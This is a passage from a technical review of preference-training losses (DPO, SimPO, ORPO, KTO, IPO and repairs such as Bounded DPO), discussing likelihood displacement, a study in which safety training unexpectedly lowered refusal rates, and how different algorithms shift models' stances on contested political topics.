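Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the averages for the chosen and rejected responses, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is a target margin, typically between 0.5 and 1.4 according to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026). That paper describes the update as strong until the chosen response leads by at least $\gamma/\beta$, measured per token. SimPO's weight on the update is still 0.5 at that point, and it shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero.

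SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which changes which pairs get the largest updates. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. If the chosen answer has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 20, the averages are −0.8 and −1.9. The chosen answer is already more likely per token, and SimPO's weight on the pair is 0.23. If the lengths are swapped, the weight is 0.97. DPO begins with a weight of 0.5 in both cases.

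SimPO has no reference model, so its loss doesn't measure how far the policy has drifted. Only the learning rate, the length of training and similar settings keep the policy near its starting point.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also drops the reference model, and it combines SFT and preference training in one loss. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, write it for a single pair as

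$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1-\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1-\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The bar marks a probability averaged over tokens (a geometric mean), and $\lambda$ weights the second term. The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response, and it keeps raising that response's probability towards 1. The second term increases the ratio of the chosen response's odds to the rejected response's, and its updates shrink as the ratio grows. When the averaged probabilities are small, the odds are close to the probabilities, so the second term behaves much like SimPO with no margin. *RainbowPO* (2024) derives a formal link between the two.

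ORPO's designers meant it to run on a base model in a single stage, but Gorbatovski and colleagues got better results with two stages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and then applied only the odds-ratio term. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with a baseline's, this version had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.1%, compared with 14.8% for single-stage ORPO and 23.4% for DPO. Two developers who both report using ORPO on the same pairs may therefore get results that differ more than those of two-stage ORPO and DPO.

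### KTO: judging each response separately

*Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO) takes its name from the psychologists who developed prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. It works on single responses labelled good or bad, as *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) notes, so a preference pair supplies one of each. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w_y\,(1 - h(x,y))\big], \qquad h(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma(\beta g - z) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \sigma(z - \beta g) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

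where $g$ is the response's gain over the reference model and $w_y$ lets the developer weight good and bad examples differently. The baseline $z$ is $\beta$ times an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. KTO rewards good responses for gaining more than this baseline and bad responses for gaining less. The reference model enters through both $g$ and $z$.

The size of KTO's update is proportional to $h(1-h)$, which is largest when $h$ is 0.5 and shrinks as $h$ approaches 0 or 1. KTO therefore makes small updates both for responses the policy has already learned and for responses it has got badly wrong. For a response three units on the wrong side of the baseline, $h(1-h)$ is 0.045, less than a fifth of its maximum. DPO's weight at the same distance is 0.95, close to its maximum.

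This difference could matter for contested questions. For example, a dataset might mostly favour pro-immigration answers but contain a few pairs with the opposite verdict. As training on the majority moves the policy away from those few pairs, DPO increases their weight while KTO reduces it. KTO's behaviour is an advantage if the unusual labels are mistakes, but if they record a minority's sincere view, KTO may leave that view out of the model.

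### Where the lost probability goes

Preference training can lower the probability of the response that annotators chose. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 0.10, and during training the chosen response falls to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.005. The chosen response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss improves from 0.693 to 0.585, even though the two responses together have lost 0.145 of probability. That probability has gone to responses that no annotator compared.

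Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. A model could reach the same ten-to-one ratio by raising the chosen response's probability to 0.20 and lowering the rejected one's to 0.02. The table compares the two outcomes under each loss, treating each response as a single token so that length has no effect. For KTO, it sets the baseline to zero and adds the two terms.

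| Loss | Start (0.10 and 0.10) | Both fall (0.05 and 0.005) | Chosen rises (0.20 and 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 25.0 | 7.28 | 7.28 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.313 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| ORPO, λ = 1 | 2.996 | 3.087 | 1.688 |

DPO, IPO and SimPO give the two outcomes exactly the same loss. KTO scores each response separately, so its losses differ, but at this value of $\beta$ the difference is too small to show at three decimal places. Only ORPO penalises the fall, through its SFT term. Its odds-ratio term alone drops from 0.693 to 0.091 when both responses fall, so the two-stage version that scored better on AlpacaEval 2 lacks this penalty.

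Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, for example from a pro-immigration answer to a paraphrase of it. Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to something much worse, such as a response with the opposite meaning.

They first looked for it in the simplest setting they could construct. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. For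 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "Yes" over "No", the preferred token also lost probability, but mostly to variants of itself such as "yes".

A language model represents each token as a vector, and it raises a token's probability by moving its internal state towards that vector. A DPO update moves the state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common largely cancels.

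Suppose a token's vector has two coordinates, one for agreement and one for plainness, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−1.2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.2, 1), where the agreement coordinate is small because both words express disagreement. The dot product with this difference is 0.8 for "No" and 1.2 for "Yes", so the update raises the score of "Yes" more than that of "No", the token it was supposed to promote.

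For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the model's internal state at one position in the text. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these states over the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of $H_w$. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The derivation treats the hidden states as freely adjustable, a simplification, so the team tested the score on real preference data. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring sets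 the chosen responses gained. Measuring how many edits separate the two texts did not predict displacement.

Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in most pairs from popular datasets take nearly the same position. If the model also represents such answers similarly, training on many value-laden pairs could move probability away from the position their answers share. This is an inference, because Razin and colleagues did not measure stances.

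### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues found a harmful case in safety training. They tried to increase refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

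On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both rates fell similarly on the test prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result, because the training's only goal was to increase refusals.

The cause appears to be the pairs in which both responses were refusals or both were non-refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, the model had written two refusals, so one refusal became the rejected response. As with "No" and "Never", the update largely cancelled what the two responses had in common. Pairs of the same kind tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

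To fix the problem, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because longer rejected responses tend to raise the score. DPO on this subset increased refusals. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Training on a separate set of responses with human labels also avoided the problem.

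Filtering removes most of the dataset. It also changes what the model learns from, since the remaining pairs have a clear contrast and any finer judgements about how to refuse are lost. The scores depend on the model being trained, so filtering the same dataset for two models would keep different pairs.

These were small models from 2024, trained on a narrow task. DPO had already made many models better at following general instructions, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often harmless. They observed displacement with both DPO and IPO, but left KTO and ORPO for later work. Their result still shows that training can have the opposite effect to the one the labels favour, since the models refused less after training on a dataset in which every mixed pair favoured refusal.

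### Repairs to the loss

Developers can also change the loss so that it penalises a fall in the chosen response. One repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$. Another, *DPO-Positive* (DPOP), subtracts a penalty from the DPO margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta g_w - \beta g_l - \lambda \max(0, -\beta g_w)\big)\big]$$

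Cho and colleagues propose a third, *Bounded DPO*. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

However far the policy lowers the rejected response, the mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference model's probability, so the gain from lowering it has a limit. Further progress has to come from raising the chosen response. Applied to the same two outcomes as before, the repaired losses are:

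| Loss | Start | Both fall | Chosen rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with SFT term, α = 1 | 2.996 | 3.580 | 2.194 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.753 | 0.585 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.635 |

All three penalise the displaced outcome, each at a price.

The SFT term can dominate training. It adds a constant $\alpha$ to the weight on the chosen response, while DPO adds at most $\beta$. With the common settings of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the SFT term is at least ten times as strong, and its share grows as DPO's weight shrinks. In a deliberately extreme test, Cho and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset. With the SFT term, the chosen responses approached a probability of 100% and the model drifted far from the reference. In their analysis of the loss, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less did not fix DPO's problem.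 Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering raised the refusal rate further.

Once the chosen response's probability is back above its reference value, DPOP's penalty disappears and its loss is identical to DPO's. In a toy task with four responses per prompt, DPOP stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but barely raised it for one prompt, and some responses outside the data gained probability. The strength of the penalty also matters. With $\lambda = 1$ in the numerical example, the loss would still fall to 0.616 as both responses lost probability. DPOP did better in the Qwen test, where it raised the probability of the chosen responses and stayed close to the reference model.

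Bounded DPO guarantees that if every training step lowers the loss, the chosen response's probability never falls below $(1-\lambda)$ times its reference value. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it can lose at most half. The proof covers the case of one pair per prompt. Lowering $\lambda$ tightens the guarantee but reduces the influence of the rejected response, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the chosen response affects training.

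Bounded DPO and IPO each fix one of two faults in DPO and keep the other. Bounded DPO still has the problem of unanimous labels, because its optimum for a single pair gives the chosen response a probability of 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO has a finite target, but both responses can lose probability while reaching it.

On IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions, Bounded DPO had the highest total score among the methods Cho and colleagues compared. With the half-billion-parameter model, it scored 27.2, against 26.5 for DPOP, 26.0 for DPO with the SFT term and 25.3 for plain DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 74.3, against 72.7 for plain DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the smaller differences could be noise. They did not test whether the variants change what models refuse or the positions they take on contested questions.

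### Rankings that training rarely corrects

Even when the loss falls, the model may still assign a higher probability to the rejected response. Chen and colleagues measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

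In one experiment, training Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data steadily reduced the loss. But when the model did best on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the reduction in loss came from widening the gap between the two responses in pairs it already ranked correctly.

A short theorem explains why. Let $c$ be the rejected response's log-probability minus the chosen response's, both under the reference model. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if its DPO loss on that pair is at or below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. If the log-probabilities are −40 for the chosen response and −38 for the rejected one, $c$ is 2, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.598. If $c$ is 50, which is possible for long responses, the loss must fall to 0.007. Chen and colleagues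 found that the hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

Low ranking accuracy does not by itself show that training failed, because even the theoretical optimum can favour a rejected response if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. Length also affects accuracy, since a longer text has a lower total probability and the chosen response is often the longer one. On one dataset, Zephyr's accuracy was 42% using total probabilities and 54% using per-token averages.

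Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the accuracy that perfect optimisation would give. For Zephyr, the median across a range of $\beta$ values was 99% using total probabilities, far above the actual 42%. This ideal relies partly on the extreme ratios that follow from unanimous labels, for which Chen and colleagues substituted a share just below 100% to keep the formula finite. Part of the gap therefore comes from comparing real training with an optimum that IPO's designers would regard as overfitting.

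Ranking accuracy is also an imperfect guide to what a model writes. Chen and colleagues found that early in training it rose with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers. Later, as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They suggest that widening the gap too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

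More recent evidence suggests that the choice of loss affects win rates less than the papers introducing new losses imply. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses after the same SFT stage, tuning each over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the losses produced win rates between 90% and 93%, and the eighth produced 87%.

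The losses divided more clearly with a larger model on more varied tasks. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 19.0% and 21.5% when trained with the four losses that compare the two responses directly (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO). It scored between 13.5% and 17.3% with four losses that score each response separately. KTO also scores responses separately but was not one of these four. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that separate scoring uses some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which does not improve their order.

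Models with similar win rates can behave differently. ArenaHard records whether a judge prefers one answer to another, so two models could tie on it even if one argues for immigration and the other declines to take a side.

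## Controlled comparisons of the positions models take

Bhatia and colleagues trained models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on the same preference pairs. The models took widely different stances, but the algorithms may not fully explain this, because the runs also used different settings, including learning rates that differed by a factor of twenty.

### Measuring drift

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They put each model through SFT and then preference training, saved copies (checkpoints) along the way, and asked every checkpoint the same 550 questions.

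The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. GPT-4o reworded statements as questions and discarded purely factual prompts. The team then kept 11 topics on which people hold conflicting values. Most PRISM contributors were fluent English speakers in the United States, Britain and Europe, so the topics are mainly those people argue about there.

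*Drift magnitude* is the change in a stance's average probability, normally from the start to the end of a training stage. The magnitudes for support, neutral and oppose sum to zero, apart from rounding, because any probability one stance gains must come from the others. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's training steps that a stance's average probability takes to enter the 95% confidence interval of its most extreme value. If the neutral probability peaks at 0.80, with an interval reaching down to 0.75, and first reaches 0.75 after 600 of 6,000 steps, the drift time is 0.1.

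### Supervised fine-tuning comes first

The SFT dataset had a large effect. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. On abortion, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.73 with WildChat and 0.10 with Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the difference to the GPT-3.5 answers in WildChat, which often decline to express an opinion.

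These changes came early. Most drift times were 0.09, roughly when the first checkpoint was saved, so the stances may have settled even sooner.

### Ordinary preference data and the value gap

The next stage used UltraFeedback, a dataset of model responses rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The version they used has 60,908 preference pairs. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on this kind of data causes "minimal to no value drift". Their figures for the small Llama model, set beside the drift from its earlier SFT on WildChat, support that conclusion on some topics better than others:

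| Topic and stance | SFT | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion: support | −0.30 | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion: neutral | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Abortion: oppose | −0.43 | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration: support | −0.12 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration: neutral | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration: oppose | −0.26 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action: support | −0.03 | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
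| Climate action: neutral | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate action: oppose | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

On abortion, preference training left most of the drift from SFT in place. On climate action, its effect is hard to call negligible. SimPO reduced neutrality by 0.24, nearly cancelling the 0.25 that SFT had added, and PPO reduced it by 0.18.

The direction of the drift also depended on the algorithm. On immigration and climate, PPO and SimPO moved probability from neutral to support, while DPO moved it mostly to opposition. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. If the probability of a neutral answer varies across a topic's 50 questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average has a standard error of about 0.06. A drift of 0.05 could then easily be chance, but drifts of 0.20 or more are less likely to be.

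Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to a narrow *value gap*, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same distribution of stances. To measure this gap, they searched the preference data for prompts similar in meaning to their evaluation questions and had GPT-4o classify the stance of both responses to each prompt.

The chosen and rejected responses can have identical stance distributions even if the two answers in every pair disagree. This would happen if half the pairs rewarded support over opposition and the other half did the reverse. The team reports that pairs often differ only in style or tone, so this kind of cancellation is less likely to be the main explanation for the match.

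Preference training can change other values even when the gap on political questions is narrow. *Where do LLM values come from* followed the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through its training stages, using 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other. A judge model scored the answers, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a ranking of 265 values. The largest changes came during SFT on instructions and during DPO. SFT moved safety-related values up the ranking, and DPO moved them back down.

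That result partly reflects refusals. In many models, the values that rise or fall together are those a model can express by refusing a request. Olmo's DPO data may therefore have changed the model's willingness to comply with requests more than its positions on contested questions. The training stages also used different data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of DPO. However, another experiment supports the idea behind the value gap. Training Olmo with DPO on only the half of a helpfulness dataset that favoured less safe values made it less safe than training on the whole dataset did, presumably because the other half had pushed the model towards safer values.

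### The same opposed pairs under three algorithms

To create a wide value gap, Bhatia and colleagues used their 9,453 synthetic pairs of supporting and opposing responses. They trained one set of models with the supporting response marked as chosen and another with the labels reversed. For the small Llama model trained on WildChat, the drifts on immigration were:

| Algorithm | Chosen responses | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
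|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Supporting | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| DPO | Supporting | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| SimPO | Supporting | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| PPO | Opposing | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| DPO | Opposing | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | Opposing | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

When the labels favoured immigration, DPO turned a mostly neutral model into one that often argued for it, while PPO had almost no effect. This is clear evidence that the outcome depended on something other than the preference pairs. The appendix shows that when the labels were reversed, DPO raised opposition by 0.46 and slightly lowered support, so DPO moved the model in the direction of the labels in both conditions. The paper's main text instead labels the 0.46 as a rise in support, which would mean that DPO had moved the model against the reversed labels.

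With DPO, the increase in support for climate action was larger on the synthetic pairs (0.44) than on UltraFeedback (0.01). With PPO it was smaller, at 0.05 compared with 0.20, and with SimPO it was about the same, at 0.24 compared with 0.27. On abortion, however, SimPO's increase in support was much larger on the synthetic pairs, at 0.43 compared with 0.11. If a narrow value gap had been the main obstacle on ordinary data, all three algorithms should have produced larger drifts on the synthetic pairs.

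The amount of training may explain part of this pattern. With batches of 32 pairs and three passes through the data, UltraFeedback gives about 5,700 updates and the synthetic dataset about 890. An algorithm that takes small steps could drift further on UltraFeedback, even though its pairs contain less information about stance.

The stance labels are also unreliable for some topics. For family values, the "opposing" responses defended traditional family structures, but the judge labelled answers by whether they supported "family and relationship values". A defence of traditional families could count as support, which probably explains why DPO raised measured support by 0.18 when the opposing responses were the chosen ones. Measured support for racism also rose by 0.18 when the chosen responses opposed racism, possibly because the judge treated opposition to racism as support for the topic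 in some answers.

### What held PPO back

Bhatia and colleagues say that PPO probably preserved the SFT model's stances because of its KL penalty. When they varied the penalty's coefficient, a large value kept the model close to its starting point, while a smaller one allowed more drift. The coefficient's effect does not explain why PPO drifted so much less than DPO.

The PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, and the DPO runs used a $\beta$ of 0.1. At the theoretical optimum, a score difference of 3 would shift the log ratio of two responses' probabilities by 60 under PPO and 30 under DPO. If both methods learned scores on the same scale, PPO should have moved the model further. A KL coefficient of 0.05 was not unusual. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, it is the fixed value in open-instruct, an open codebase for training language models.

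The learning rate is another possible explanation. It was $10^{-5}$ for DPO and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for both PPO and SimPO, so DPO could change the model's parameters much faster. SimPO's results make this explanation more plausible, because SimPO has neither a reference model nor a KL penalty and still produced much smaller drifts than DPO on most topics. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO's target margin, $\gamma$, limits its updates, but the drifts stayed largely the same when they varied $\gamma$.

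The team took its settings from earlier work on each method, so the experiment reasonably compares the methods as developers commonly run them, but it cannot isolate the effect of the algorithms. That would require trying several learning rates for each algorithm, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did when they compared win rates.

The results for models that began with SFT on Alpaca weaken the general claim that PPO preserves stances. When the chosen responses were the opposing ones, PPO moved these models further than DPO did. It raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO, and reduced support for climate action by 0.41, compared with 0.25. These PPO runs used the same KL coefficient and learning rate that had left the WildChat model almost unchanged.

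A possible reason is that PPO learns only from responses the model produces. A WildChat model that nearly always gives neutral answers produces few one-sided ones for the reward model to reward. An Alpaca model takes positions more often, so the reward model has more contrasting answers to score.

The appendix gives identical drift magnitudes for the small Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, across all 11 topics and all three algorithms, but different drift times. One set of magnitudes is almost certainly a copying error. The figures still show that PPO can produce large drifts, but it is unclear which of the two models they describe.

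The reward model could also influence PPO's result. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied 10 open reward models and found that they inherited value biases from their base language models. Two reward models trained on the same immigration pairs could therefore score a new answer differently if they started from different base models. DPO has no separate reward model through which such a bias could enter.

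### DPO's coefficient and starting point

Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO produces less drift because the model stays closer to the reference model, and they report that an ablation confirmed this. In the standard theory, a smaller $\beta$ instead lets the model move further from the reference model. Their observation could still be correct for a short training run, but it would need a different explanation.

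In the DPO gradient, $\beta$ affects both the initial size of the update and how quickly it shrinks. The update is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta G)$, where $G$ is the chosen response's gain minus the rejected one's. At the start, $G$ is zero, and this factor is 0.05 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.005 for $\beta = 0.01$. By the time $G$ reaches 40, the factors are about 0.0018 and 0.0040, so the smaller $\beta$ now gives the larger updates. A run that stopped early could therefore drift less with a small $\beta$, even though a longer run would drift more. This assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, which most developers use, rescales updates and would remove much of the early difference.

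The team also claims that DPO strongly amplifies stances the SFT model already favours but only partly shifts the model towards others. The small Qwen model trained on WildChat fits this claim. DPO raised its support for immigration by 0.56 when the labels favoured it, but raised opposition by only 0.16 when they did not. The Llama model fits less well, because DPO raised its opposition to abortion by 0.90. Opposition must therefore have started at 0.10 or below and ended as the dominant stance.

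Bhatia and colleagues attribute the amplification to a stronger gradient when the SFT model already gives the chosen response a high probability. But DPO's initial weight on a pair is the same whichever response the model favours, so the cause remains open. *Where do LLM values come from* provides some independent support for the pattern, reporting larger changes in Olmo when the DPO data reinforced the model's existing values.

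### Six methods and the model's internals

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared how six methods affect a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, KTO and GRPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each by how it compares with the group's average.

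Their main tool was the *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations. The team recorded the activations at the end of the chosen response and at the end of the rejected one, subtracted one set from the other, and trained the probe to tell which response was which. A more accurate probe means that the difference between chosen and rejected responses is easier to read from the model's internals. The table sets the probe results beside scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked by a judge model:

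| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Probe accuracy on Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 | Baseline |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 | About the same |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 | About the same |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 | Highest |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 | Higher |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 | Lower |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 | Lower |

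All the methods except ORPO left conversation scores nearly unchanged. The methods' internal effects varied more. The team used *crosscoders*, which describe the activations of two models with a common set of features, to compare each trained model with its starting point. DPO tended to change the direction of features that the two models shared, while ORPO tended to weaken them.

These comparisons do not hold the data completely fixed. Sinha and colleagues used different versions of UltraFeedback to suit the methods: ordinary preference pairs for DPO and SimPO, a version with several comparisons per prompt for PPO and GRPO, and separately labelled responses for KTO. DPO and SimPO offer a cleaner comparison because they used the same version. Even with the same data, probe accuracy fell under DPO and stayed about the same under SimPO.

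Probe accuracy is also weak evidence of what a model will write. DPO lowered probe accuracy on Llama while slightly raising its MT-Bench score. The model could have lost some of the internal distinction between chosen and rejected responses without producing worse answers, and the study did not measure stances. Sinha and colleagues also report their feature analysis inconsistently, giving the size of their feature dictionary as 4,096 but discussing features numbered 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132.

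Llama's score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 with ORPO, a drop too large to be noise in the judge's scores. This is weak evidence about ORPO in general, because ORPO barely changed SmolLM3's score, and Gorbatovski and colleagues had trained a larger Llama model with it without a comparable collapse. Poorly chosen settings could cause such a drop, but Sinha and colleagues do not establish the cause. A developer who saw only the damaged model might blame the preference data, although five other methods had used versions of the same dataset without similar harm.

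### Reproducing the positions of different populations

A model can also represent other people's positions when asked to do so. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested how well models predicted answers to the World Values Survey in 59 countries. They described a population by its country and by characteristics such as age or education, gave the model a survey question, and read off the probability it assigned to each answer. They then compared that distribution with the real one:

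$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \text{JSD}(D_{\text{human}}, D_{\text{model}})$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two distributions are and equals zero when they match. Suppose 60% of a group favours a policy and 40% opposes it, while the model predicts 90% and 10%. The accuracy, which is one minus the JSD, is about 0.91 with base-2 logarithms. The team also measured how evenly accuracy was spread across countries by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. They reported both measures because a model can score well on evenness by being equally inaccurate everywhere.

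The models simulated people in wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. Preference training, using DPO and GRPO with human and AI labels, did not systematically improve accuracy or make it more even across countries. Human labels generally preserved accuracy better than AI labels did.

The comparison of human and AI labels tests the effect of the data, while the comparison of DPO and GRPO tests the effect of the training procedure. Jian and colleagues also measured how well models predict people's answers, whereas the immigration experiments measured the stances models take. A model might accurately predict how older people in Egypt answer a question about immigration but take a different position, or none, when a user asks it the same question. Preference training could change either its predictions or its stance without changing the other, so a shift in stance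 does not by itself show that the model has become worse at representing people who disagree.

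## Fixed responses or the model's own samples

PPO and DPO use different losses and train on different text. PPO trains on fresh samples from the policy, while DPO normally trains on a fixed set of responses. Researchers can separate the effects of these two differences by keeping the loss the same and changing only the source of the responses. In most such experiments, the model trained on its own samples writes better answers, although both versions start from the same preference pairs.

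### The on-policy loop

A developer with a fixed set of pairs can run DPO or IPO on-policy as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to the pairs.
2. Give the current policy a prompt and sample two or more responses.
3. Score the responses with the reward model, and mark the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.
4. Update the policy on the new pair with the usual loss.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated policy.

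Annotators take part only before step 1. Every later label is a prediction of what they would have chosen, so the loop adds no new human judgement, however long it runs.

Some developers draw new responses for every update, and others work in rounds. Kim and colleagues describe a version in which the policy from one round becomes the reference model for the next, which weakens the penalty for drift. If the scores stay fixed and every round reaches its optimum, five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ produce the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.1$, because each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$.

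Fresh samples change which mistakes training can correct. In the earlier example with three possible answers, offline DPO could not correct a policy that gave 94% of its probability to C, the survey of both sides, because no pair contained C. If that policy generated its own pairs, about 11% of them would set C against one of the one-sided answers, and the reward model's score for C would determine which way training moved the policy. Zhao and colleagues point out more generally that online preference training exposes ranking failures that fixed comparisons miss, but is still limited by what the model produces.

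The course of training also differs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and with PPO, and checked at intervals whether the current update made the finished model's answers more likely. DPO's updates did so throughout. PPO's updates were mostly unrelated to the final answers and sometimes made them slightly less likely, as one would expect when the training text keeps changing.

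### One loss, two sources of responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared training on fixed responses with training on the model's own samples, using the IPO loss for both. They used four public preference datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chatbot answers. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair in place of human annotators. The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. For the on-policy runs, the team fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label the policy's own responses.

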